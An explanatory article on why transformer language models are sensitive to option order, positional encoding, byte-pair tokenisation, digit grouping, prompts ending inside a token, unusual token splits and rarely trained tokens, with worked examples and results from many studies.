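# Why transformer language models are sensitive to tokenisation, formatting, order and position

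## How a transformer reads its input, and what robustness means

A language model is a program that takes text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, a version of the network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. These models pass difficult exams, yet a model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly can get it wrong when the options are reordered or the punctuation between them changes. A model can also give the same answer after an edit reverses the question's meaning. Explaining either error requires knowing what the network receives as input and how information gets from there to the answer.

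### From text to a probability

Before a transformer processes the prompt "Which planet is the largest? A. Mars B. Jupiter C. Venus. Answer:", a fixed program called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one, that the network receives as a single number. "Jupiter" may be one token or two, depending on which pieces of text are on the tokeniser's list, and the number does not encode the token's spelling.

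For each number the network looks up a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand values. Stacked on top of each other, the vectors form a matrix X with one row per token. The rows then pass through a series of layers, and in each layer one operation, attention, moves information between positions. The rest of the layer works on every position separately. Attention computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

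where Q, K and V (queries, keys and values) are three versions of X, which the network gets by multiplying X with three matrices of learned weights. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions: the score for positions i and j is large when query i and key j point in similar directions. The number d is the length of a query or key vector, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with that length. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying by V then gives each position a weighted average of the values at other positions.

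A decoder-only transformer adds a causal mask, the rule that each position may attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, writes the mask as a matrix M added to QKᵀ/√d before the softmax. Its entries are minus infinity for every later position, and the softmax turns those into weights of exactly zero. In the planet question, the vector at "Mars" can therefore take in the question but nothing about Jupiter or Venus, while the vector at "Venus" can take in everything before it. If Mars is listed last instead, its vector can take in the other options, but theirs can take in nothing about Mars. A human reader treats the two lists as the same, but the network computes a different vector for the same option.

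Order also enters through the positional encoding, a signal that carries the tokens' positions. Developers add it because the attention formula, without the mask, doesn't use token order, so shuffling the rows of X shuffles the outputs in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged. RoPE, a common positional encoding, rotates each query and key by an angle set by its position. When the network multiplies query i with key j, the two rotations partly cancel and the score becomes qᵢᵀR(i−j)kⱼ/√d, where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens. Moving an option changes its distance from the word "Answer", which can change how much weight that option gets.

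Each layer also has residual connections, which add the layer's output to each token's existing vector. Without them, every layer would replace that vector with a mixture of other vectors.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position (here the colon after "Answer") to predict the next token. This vector yields a score for every token on the tokeniser's list, and another softmax converts the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.90 for "B", 0.06 for "A" and the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. An evaluator can take the most probable letter, or have the model write text by repeatedly drawing one token, appending it to the input and running the network again. Some of the experiments below use decision models, which return probabilities over a supplied list of options in one pass and write no text.

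The weights begin as random numbers. In next-token training, the network processes large amounts of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the network gave to the actual next token, computes −log p, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce this number. The causal mask stops each position from accessing the token it must predict, so the program can train efficiently on all positions of a text at once. The objective rewards any regularity that helps predict the next token, but it has no term for meaning or for giving the same answer to two versions of a question. Developers then post-train the model on example answers, human preference judgements or problems with checkable solutions. This changes the weights further but usually leaves the tokeniser and the mask unchanged.

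### Two demands

Here, a model is robust if its answer stays the same when the input's meaning does, and changes when the meaning changes in a way that affects the correct answer.

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, give an example of the first failure. They asked a model for the title of a film in which Freida Pinto played Usha Vance and supplied the same evidence in three orders. The model returned three different titles, one of them correct.

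*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) tested several designs, one of which illustrates the second demand. The network encodes each option separately, without the question, then compares the option vectors with a vector for the question, so the order of the options cannot affect the result. But on questions of the form "which is NOT ...", this design reached 44.4% accuracy, against 68.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the option tokens being unable to attend to the question, so that small details of it get lost. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the figure measures accuracy on negated questions rather than how many answers failed to change. Still, it shows why the first demand is not enough, since a program that returned "Jupiter" to every question would meet it.

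### Measuring sensitivity

Almost all the standard measures concern the first demand. Suppose someone puts four questions to a model under three option orders and writes down the content of each chosen option. (The letter is no use, since "B" stands for something else after a reordering.) The results in this invented table look steady from the bottom row alone:

| Question | Correct answer | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
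|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest planet | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter | Jupiter |
| Metal that is liquid at room temperature | mercury | mercury | lead | mercury |
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Sydney |
| Smallest prime number | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Spread is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy on one task across prompts with the same meaning. Here the spread is zero, but worst-case accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly under every tested version, is 25%, because the model answers only the Jupiter question correctly in all three orders. Testing more versions can lower this figure but not raise it, so a result from a handful of orders is an upper limit.

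The flip rate measures how often the chosen answer changes, and researchers define it in two ways. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts the questions whose chosen content changes at least once across the tested orders, which gives two out of four, or 50%. Liu and colleagues count the pairs of orders that yield different answers. Two of the three pairs disagree for the mercury and Canberra questions and none do for the other two questions, so the average is 33%. This difference is easy to overlook when comparing studies, especially because only the first rate systematically rises with the number of orders.

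Neither version needs an answer key, which is convenient, but it means that a model can score well by being consistently wrong, as it is on the prime-number question. The two kinds of measure still constrain each other. Ok and colleagues point out that, when every question goes through the same rotations of its options, accuracy under any two rotations can differ by at most the flip rate, because a question that never flips adds the same amount to both. A small difference in accuracy does not guarantee a low flip rate, as the table shows. They also derive an upper limit on the flip rate. A question can flip only if at least one of its answers is wrong, so with K options, K rotations and average accuracy A, the flip rate cannot exceed K(1 − A). A model with 90% accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 40% of them, so some of the apparent stability of strong models follows from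 their high accuracy.

Real models show much the same pattern as the table. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, put 1,700 questions to a range of models with the options in their original order and in reverse. When the order was reversed, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62, and moved from one wrong option to another on 52 further questions. In total, 170 answers changed, for a net gain of six correct answers.

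Some of those changes might have happened anyway. A model that draws its tokens at random can answer identical requests differently. Fixed-order repetition, which means asking the same question several times with nothing changed, measures how often this happens. Song and colleagues compared eight identical requests with eight option orders. Two versions of Jev, a commercial decision model, lost about 9% of their initially correct answers at least once under repetition and 27–28% under reordering. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model that writes text, lost 42.1% under repetition, and reordering added only 5.9 points. Judged by the reordering figures alone, GLM-5.3-Flash would seem the most order-sensitive of the three, but most of its instability has nothing to do with order. An imitation of Jev never changed its answers under repetition but lost 23.2% of its correct answers under reordering.

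The same control works with other tasks. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers to questions about what is in front of or behind what 96.4% of the time when the prompts were identical and 87.9% of the time when the presentation varied, leaving an 8.5-point gap to explain. Ambiguous questions also raise the flip rate for any model, so *Maya a1* (2026), a study of a decision model of that name, compares models only on identical items.

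### Four meanings of "intrinsic"

Writers on these failures often call them intrinsic to the models. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes one class of failures as usually intrinsic to the architecture, but traces a large group within that class, including order effects, to the training text, the causal mask and training on human feedback. Calling a failure intrinsic can mean at least four different things, and different evidence bears on each.

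The strongest claim is that the architecture forces something whatever the weights. For example, if "Mars" comes before "Jupiter" in a list of options, no amount of training will put information from "Jupiter" into the vector at "Mars" under the ordinary causal mask. This limits the route information can take, but it need not cause a wrong answer, because the final position has access to all the options and could, with suitable weights, pick the same one in any order.

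Researchers can measure how much such a component contributes by changing it and holding the rest fixed. Liu and colleagues trained a decision model of 1.7 billion weights twice on the same data, once with the ordinary mask and once with tree attention. In tree attention, each option attends to the question and to itself but not to other options, and all options start from the same position number. Average accuracy was 67.9% both times, but with tree attention the pairwise flip rate fell from 12.7% to zero and worst-case accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.9%. When they put the new mask into the ordinary model without retraining it, the flips also vanished, but average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The flips therefore depend on the ordinary mask and position numbers, though the flip rate under them can differ from 12.7%. On the same tests, two released decision models of around 4 billion weights,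 d3-mini and Kev, flipped on 5.9% and 17.7% of pairs, although these two differ in more than their training.

A weaker claim is that the architecture favours some positions before training starts. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a bias towards early positions from the causal mask, because over many layers early tokens can reach the final position by far more paths than late ones. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections, which favour the end of the input, and derives that tokens in the middle often have less influence than those at either end.

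Testing an untrained network is the direct check, since its random weights have not been shaped by text. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues took the strength of the residual connections from trained networks, which brings learned effects back in. He instead used a 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and measured how strongly a small change at each input position affects the final position's state. Changes at the beginning and end had far more effect than changes in the middle, and removing RoPE left the curve almost unchanged. Chowdhury does not equate this influence with retrieving a fact correctly, or claim that training cannot overcome the bias toward the beginning and end.

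Other limitations are learned from the training text or the training objective. One is a tendency to give some option letters extra probability regardless of the answers they label. Across 41 open models, Ok and colleagues found that when reordering the options changed a model's answer, the answers tended towards those letters. Learned causes are harder to isolate, because nobody retrains a large model from scratch to remove one regularity from its data. Liu and colleagues ran a partial test by arranging their training examples so that the correct option appeared equally often in every position. The ordinary model's worst-case accuracy was still 10.4 points below its average, so an uneven answer key in those examples cannot be the cause. But they started from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had already been trained on other text, and biases learned from that text could still be the cause.

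Finally, some apparent failures of the model are products of the test. Repeating the test in a fixed order reveals changes caused by random sampling, but finding other artefacts requires examining the questions themselves. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini score each option separately, so the order of the options could not affect the scores. Accuracy was only 77.4% on questions whose correct answer was D, which could be mistaken for position bias. The low figure was due to a set of 41 questions with correct answers such as "all of the above", which make little sense when scored alone. In 37 of the 41, that answer was at D. Excluding these questions raised accuracy at D to 82.6%.

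## Letters and digits hidden inside tokens

A token's number does not encode its spelling, so longer tokens hide more of the text's spelling from the model. Making every character a token would hide nothing, but Meister (2026) notes in *TokEval* that this makes inputs much longer, which raises the cost of training and running a model. Most developers instead use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which gives frequent strings their own tokens.

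### How byte-pair encoding builds its list

BPE starts with a collection of text split into single characters or into bytes, the units in which computers store characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring pieces, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece and adds that piece to a list of pieces. It repeats these steps until the list reaches a size the developers set, often 100,000 pieces or more.

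Suppose the text contains "straw" five times, "raw" four times, "ray" three times and "stay" twice. The most frequent pair is r followed by a, which occurs in the first three words, 12 times in all. Four merges go like this:

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + a | 12 | s-t-ra-w, ra-w, ra-y, s-t-a-y |
| 2 | ra + w | 9 | s-t-raw, raw, ra-y, s-t-a-y |
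| 3 | s + t | 7 | st-raw, raw, ra-y, st-a-y |
| 4 | st + raw | 5 | straw, raw, ra-y, st-a-y |

The list now holds ten pieces, numbered in the order they were added: the letters s, t, r, a, w and y (1 to 6), "ra" (7), "raw" (8), "st" (9) and "straw" (10). To encode a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. The word "stray" becomes st-ra-y, so the model receives 9, 7, 6. For "straw", which differs by one letter, the model receives only 10.

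### Letters

A model that receives the token IDs 8 for "raw" and 10 for "straw" cannot tell from them that one word contains the other. It can learn spelling only from how tokens occur in text, and only to the extent that spelling helps predict the next token. Spelling can help when related words have no tokens in common. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) gives the example of GPT-2's tokeniser, which keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". Because a token always has the same spelling, a network could in principle store the letters of every token in its weights. The tokeniser therefore makes spelling harder to learn but, unlike an architectural limitation, does not make errors unavoidable regardless of the training text.

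Letter tasks differ in what the model must have learned about its tokens. In *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) split "strawberry" into "Straw" and "berry". To count the r's, a model must know that the first token has one and the second has two, then add them. To reverse a word, it must also know the order of the letters. The toy tokeniser encodes "straw" as the single number 10, but its reversal, "warts", as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. To write a list of words whose initials form a given acronym, a model needs the first letter of every word it might use. Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning in steps can't make up for a missing count, since the steps start from the same incomplete information.

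The list of tokens still includes single characters, so an experimenter can split the same text into different tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, text split into one token per character, without retraining it. Accuracy at counting the most common letter in a short string rose from 66.5% to 73.5%, and accuracy at writing words for a five-letter acronym rose from 49.7% to 57.4%. Accuracy at choosing the right description of a piece of code rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Only the tokenisation differed, so the usual tokens must have caused some of the errors.

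The test does not show that hidden letters caused all of the errors. With every letter in its own token, the model still miscounted more than a quarter of the time. Some of those errors may be due to the unfamiliar input, because Llama was trained on text tokenised in the usual way. The same change lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 52.7% on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation, so visible letters are apparently of limited use to a model that has rarely had to read them one by one.

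Models also find it easier to tell which letters a token contains than where they are. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models, most of them from 2024, on strings of 4 to 10 characters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89.5% of the time but found the position of its first occurrence only 64.7% of the time. The paper also reports correlations between correct answers and properties of the word, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. Accuracy at counting letters was barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average), but it fell with the length of the word (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). Accuracy at finding the first occurrence fell with the length of the token containing the letter (−0.23), which fits the idea that long tokens obscure positions. On average, though, it was more strongly correlated with the letter's distance from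 the start of the word (−0.31).

Newer models do much better on single words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. Several were almost always right about whether a string contains a given letter. With four solved examples in the prompt, the Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights gave the correct length of a string 69.8%, 88.0% and 95.8% of the time. But no model could reliably copy out the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75% of the time. None of these tests covers the largest commercial models, and the miscounted "strawberry" of 2024 doesn't show how those models perform now.

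Larni and colleagues also compared English words with random strings of the same lengths. The tokenisers cut English into pieces of 3.2 characters on average and random strings into pieces of 1.9, so more of the letters in random strings are visible to the model. Of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts, 172 showed no significant difference. Random strings were easier in 23 of the other 25, whereas English would be expected to be easier if familiarity with the words helped.

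They also found that when models answered without written-out reasoning or examples, accuracy at giving an English word's length fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. This result is harder to interpret, because words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to count in any case. The input does not show the letters of a one-token word separately, so the models had evidently learned the lengths of those tokens to reach 97.7%.

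### Digits

Plain BPE treats digits like letters, so a number gets its own token if it is frequent enough. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives an example from GPT-3's tokeniser, where 710 might be one token and 711 two. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI replaced this with a tokeniser that has a token for every string of one, two or three digits and splits longer numbers into threes from the left. It splits 1234567 into 123 456 7, whereas people inserting commas group the digits from the right, as 1 234 567.

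With cuts from the left, what a token stands for depends on how many digits follow it. The token 123 means 1,230,000 in 1234567 and 12,300,000 in 12345678. An addition from Singh and Strouse's study shows what this does to the groups:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Sum | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

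On the right, each token of the sum comes from the two tokens above it: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. On the left, the first tokens add up to 830 + 352 = 1182, and a carry from the middle column makes this 1183. The first token of the answer holds only three digits, 118, so the 3 moves into the next token, before the 15 from the middle column. To produce 315, the model has to combine digits from two columns and shift both, and it has to work out from the length of the answer that it needs to shift them.

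Singh and Strouse tested the effect on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers with eight solved examples in the prompt. They made the tokeniser group digits from the right by inserting commas, which it never merges with digits. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the gain did not depend on commas being familiar. Separators that kept the grouping from the left did not help, so the larger number of tokens did not explain the gain either.

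The errors support the same conclusion. When the sum had more digits than either number added, GPT-3.5's accuracy with cuts from the left was 8.25%. In nearly all the failures, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. In the example above, the fourth digit is the 3 that changes tokens. The number of carries had no clear effect, although more carries make addition harder for people.

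Those models are long out of date, and adding commas changes the text. The later experiment by Zheng and colleagues avoids the second problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also groups digits from the left, and they regrouped them from the right without inserting anything. On 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, this raised accuracy from 36.5% to 70.2%, by far the largest gain among their four tasks. Regrouping digits changes the input less than separating letters does, because the model still receives three-digit tokens like those it was trained on.

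Developers have not settled on one scheme since. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that the Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's open models and newer Llama versions use tokens of up to three digits. *IGC* (2025), a study that adds a calculator to Llama 3.1, confirms that this model groups digits from the left. Trinity Large groups them from the right, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason.

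Giving each digit its own token avoids the alignment problem but uses more tokens. In models trained for comparison in *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), single-digit tokens gave better results than tokens of up to three digits. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that this is because a model with single-digit tokens only has to compute the next digit in each pass, whereas a model that writes "578" as one token has to compute all three digits at once.

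Meister trained models that differed only in their tokenisers, and found that measures of digit handling correlated with accuracy on tasks. One measure is an F1 score for how well a tokeniser's cuts match groups of three digits counted from the right. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the tokeniser's cuts that are in the correct places and the share of the correct places where it cuts. For 1234567, cutting from the left scores 0, single digits score 0.5 and cutting from the right scores 1. The measure marks single digits down by definition, even though they line up correctly in addition.

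Decimals raise a related problem. In 2024, several chatbots claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which became a standard example of models failing at a trivial task. If the digits after the point form one token, the model has to compare 11 with 9, and 11 is the larger whole number. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, attributes the error to tokenisation and says that state-of-the-art models make it, but an example in a survey is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Tokenisation may not be the whole explanation either, because training text also contains version numbers, and version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

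Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested a harder comparison on several smaller open models: numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models ranked them correctly only 50–70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet Yuchi and colleagues could estimate the size of either kind of number from the vectors inside the network with a single linear formula, with a relative error of about 2.3% on simple synthetic text and 19% on scientific papers. The network had worked out roughly how large the numbers were, and the answers made poor use of it. (Very close pairs may be beyond the internal estimate too. 570 and 580 differ by less than 2%.)

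### Counting errors with other causes

Letter counting shows a similar gap. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion weights complete sentences like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with one token. The correct answers were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing would score 33%, and the models scored close to that. Qwen and Gemma mostly answered 1 regardless of the word. The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a network's vectors. The probes could read the count in early and middle layers, while components in the last layers lowered the probability of the correct number. If that is right, much of the failure happens after the network has recovered the letters.

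But a probe can predict a letter count even when the model doesn't encode one. Words that contain a letter three times are usually long, so a probe that picks up word length will often guess the count. Datta and colleagues tested their probes on new words, which rules out memorising but not this shortcut. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) rules it out by using words with the same number of repeated letters, and by choosing the letter to be counted evenly from those that occur at every count. In 14 of 16 models given three solved examples, probes could still read the count better than the remaining shortcuts could explain, by up to 26 percentage points. The later layers therefore do have count information to lose, but probably less than the earlier probes suggested.

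Models also miscount when the tokeniser hides nothing they need. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven open models from 2024 and 2025 the same lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items there were. This requires telling items apart, but no spelling. All seven models scored 7 to 24 points higher on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, although the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. The extra tokens did not make these lists harder to count, as they should have if splitting words into pieces were the problem. Random strings are also more distinctive, which may have helped, so tokenisation could still matter in some other way.

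The models also made different kinds of errors, which counts against any explanation based on the input alone. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. The larger Gemma model also often gave a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. Llama's wrong answers were almost always too low, and OLMo's clustered on a few mid-sized numbers. Some of this comes from later training. In Qwen2.5-32B, instruction tuning widened the accuracy gap between even and odd list lengths from 47 points to 77.

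As with letters, models that answered wrongly usually still encoded the correct number internally. A probe recovered the true count in 85–96% of these cases, against about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct the errors by reversing and halving the output of one late component. This repaired 20–25% of the odd-length errors in two Qwen models but only about 6% in Gemma, although Gemma makes the same kind of mistake. In Qwen2.5-32B, the change fixed 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct answers wrong.

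Prompting Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma to write out the items before giving the number was much simpler and worked better. Both models got about 98–100% right. The lists were still split into the same tokens, so those tokens had not prevented a correct count.

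## Token boundaries, unusual splits and rarely trained tokens

Because the token list still includes single characters, most strings have many possible splits. With the ten-piece list above, "straw" can be a single token, st-raw, st-ra-w, s-t-r-a-w or any of three other splits. The tokeniser always picks the single token, so the network never receives the other six in training. The network also learns to generate text using the tokeniser's splits. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that typically fewer than 0.5% of generated tokens differ from the tokeniser's own split of the text, although a much larger share of texts contain at least one such token.

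### Prompts that end inside a token

Most tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it, so " Paris" is one token and the natural continuation of "The capital of France is". If the prompt already ends with a space, " Paris" would add a second one. The model can still write "Paris" without a space, but a separate space token rarely precedes an ordinary word in tokenised training text. "Paris" therefore gets too little probability, and less natural continuations get more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial-token problem. It is why guides advise against ending a prompt with a space.

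*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OLMo2-1B, a small open model. The tokeniser splits the prompt "Hello wor" into "Hello" and " wor", and the model then gives the token "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. If the prompt is "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high. The extra letters made "world" less likely, when they should have made it more likely.

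The low probability is correct as a prediction about tokens. If the text had continued with "ld", the tokeniser would have used the single token " world", so the token " wor" is good evidence that "ld" does not come next. A model that has better learned how its tokeniser splits text should therefore do worse here. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason larger models in their tests lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones.

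English speakers can avoid the problem by ending prompts with a complete word, since tokens in most tokenisers do not extend past a space. That doesn't work in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Xu and colleagues found that 14–25% of word boundaries in Chinese Wikipedia articles fell inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. The figure was 3–38% in German, which joins words into compounds. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation marks fell inside a token for six of the seven tokenisers, because strings like "():" are often single tokens.

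Xu and colleagues measured this effect by telling models to repeat a sentence or a piece of code and supplying the start of the repetition. In the German cases, the supplied text ended after a complete word but partway through a token. For example, "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" and "gelb", but a tokeniser may split it into "E", "igel" and "b", so "Ei" ends after the first letter of "igel". Across models and domains, accuracy was 61 to 96 points lower than when the researchers cut the same prompt back to the previous token boundary. The models added spaces, skipped characters or used a synonym, even though the prompt contained the correct text.

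These prompts all end inside a token, so the drops measure the problem's severity, not its frequency. Chat users rarely encounter it, because special tokens separate their message from the reply. It is more common in code completion, because programmers often pause in the middle of a name.

### Correcting the probabilities

The error comes from asking for the next token when the user wants the next piece of text. The probability of a completion, given a prompt, should be

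P(text begins with prompt + completion) / P(text begins with prompt).

Each of these probabilities is a sum over all token sequences that begin with the string, including sequences whose last token extends past its end. Suppose that after "Hello" a model assigns probabilities of 0.0300 to " world", 0.0015 to " work" and 0.0005 to " wor", and that no other token begins with " wor". (Only the first number comes from the real example.) The sum is 0.0320, so the probability that the next letter after " wor" is "l" is about 0.0300/0.0320, or 94%.

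The number of sequences grows rapidly with the length of the prompt. Hayase and colleagues estimate that summing over all of them for a 100-character excerpt would require processing about 10³⁰ tokens. Their method, ByteSampler, needs 24.2 tokens on average, compared with 23.5 for ordinary processing. It needs so few because BPE's choice of a token depends on only a limited number of the characters after it, so the end of the prompt can affect only the last few tokens. ByteSampler builds a tree of the possible endings, removes those containing pairs of neighbouring tokens that the tokeniser would never produce, and adds up the probabilities of the rest.

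The method is exact except that it omits the probability the model gives to splits the tokeniser never produces. This omission is usually small. *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (2026) cites earlier work in which counting all splits improved a text's log-likelihood by less than half a percent in most cases.

When Hayase and colleagues cut English texts at random places, OLMo2-1B predicted the next character correctly 29.5% of the time with ordinary tokenisation and 81.6% with ByteSampler. Token healing, an older shortcut, reached 71.6%. It deletes the last token of the prompt and makes the model's new tokens match the deleted text, but sometimes one token is not far enough to go back. Xu and colleagues compared the methods on their repetition task with Qwen3-32B:

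| Prompt and method | Chinese | German | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends inside a token | 15.4% | 16.4% | 5.1% |
| Cut back to a token boundary | 93.9% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Ends inside a token, with token healing | 99.1% | 83.2% | 94.1% |
| Ends inside a token, with ByteSampler | 100% | 100% | 100% |

ByteSampler does better than cutting the prompt back because it keeps the last word as evidence. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the network already assigned more probability to the right continuation, and the forced boundary caused the errors.

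### Unusual splits earlier in the prompt

Models handle an unusual split much better when it occurs earlier in the prompt, where they have to process it but not complete it. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 benchmarks with the prompts randomly split into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its original score on average, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. With one token per character, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

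These averages are inflated because guessing also earns points on multiple-choice questions. OLMo's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random splits. The model kept about half its score, but if guessing gives 25%, it lost almost three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Models learn to answer such prompts during post-training. Base models, which have had next-token training but no post-training, responded to character-level prompts with garbled text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome", even though they recognised the words. When asked to repeat a word given in an unusual split, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained version 92.0%. But neither could reliably tell an unusual split from a real spelling mistake (48.2% and 55.8%, where guessing gives 50%). Zheng and colleagues conclude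 that both versions treat the prompt as badly misspelled. The base model continues in the same style, while the post-trained model has learned to answer fluently whatever the instruction looks like.

To test this, they fine-tuned a small Llama base model on instructions and responses. Afterwards, 79% of the words it wrote in reply to character-level prompts were common English words. When they repeated the training without the markers that separate an instruction from its response, the figure was 7%.

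Most of this evidence is from English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) covers six benchmarks across 27 languages. Random splits cut Llama-3.1-8B's score by 24% on average, Qwen3-8B's by 11% and Gemma-3-12B's by 10%. Scores fell further in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into more pieces. Fine-tuning on varied splits of English text alone also made the models more robust in other languages, which is further evidence that the weakness comes from training on one split per text.

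### When the tokeniser itself varies the split

Ordinary tokenisation can also split the same characters differently depending on the surrounding text. *Debugging code world models* (2026), a study of models that predict what a program will do, gives the example of the separator `-.`, which is one token on its own. The tokeniser splits `a-.-.b` into `a`, `-`, `.-`, `.` and `b`, so the separator occurs twice in the string but its token never appears. The model fails to find the separator and predicts the wrong result for a command that splits the string at it.

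*Say Anything but This* (Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee, 2026) argues that models often fail to treat different tokens for the same word as equivalent. The researchers bracketed 5% of the content words in news articles and told Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 270 million to 30 billion weights to replace only those words. In more than 11,000 attempts, models from every family sometimes returned the same word encoded as different tokens. The researchers call these cases phantom edits and believe the models mistook a new token for a new word. Larger models were not consistently better at the task.

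In Gemma3-4B, 72.2% of the phantom edits replaced one token with another. Ayoobi and colleagues attribute this mainly to words that have separate tokens with and without a leading space. Another 19.7% increased the number of tokens, as when "unbelievable" became un-bel-ievable. When they blocked the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits, the rate of phantom edits fell to between 0% and about 5%, and the models replaced more words.

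A simpler explanation is that the models copied these words instead of replacing them. A word's token often depends on whether a space or a bracket comes before it, so copying the word without its bracket can change the token. Splits like un-bel-ievable may have the same cause, since many words are single tokens only after a space. Blocking the new token also makes the word harder to copy, so replacements should rise under either explanation. Asking the models to copy the articles without replacing anything would show how many tokens change anyway. For now, the phantom edits are weak evidence of confusion about meaning. Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks measure the effect of unusual splits on answers more directly.

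### Rarely trained tokens

Developers usually build the token list before they train the model, and often from different text. A string can be common enough in the text used to build the list to get a token, but hardly occur in the training text. BPE also leaves pieces on the list that were only steps towards longer tokens. GPT-2's tokeniser has a token for " TheNitrome", a fragment of the username " TheNitromeFan". The full name has its own token, which the tokeniser uses wherever the name occurs, so the network almost never receives the fragment.

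A token's input vector gets useful updates only when the token occurs in the training text. Otherwise it stays near its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training program reduces all weights slightly at each step. When a user types the string, the network receives a vector that training never connected with the string's meaning, and it may respond with something unrelated. People call these glitch tokens, and the best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

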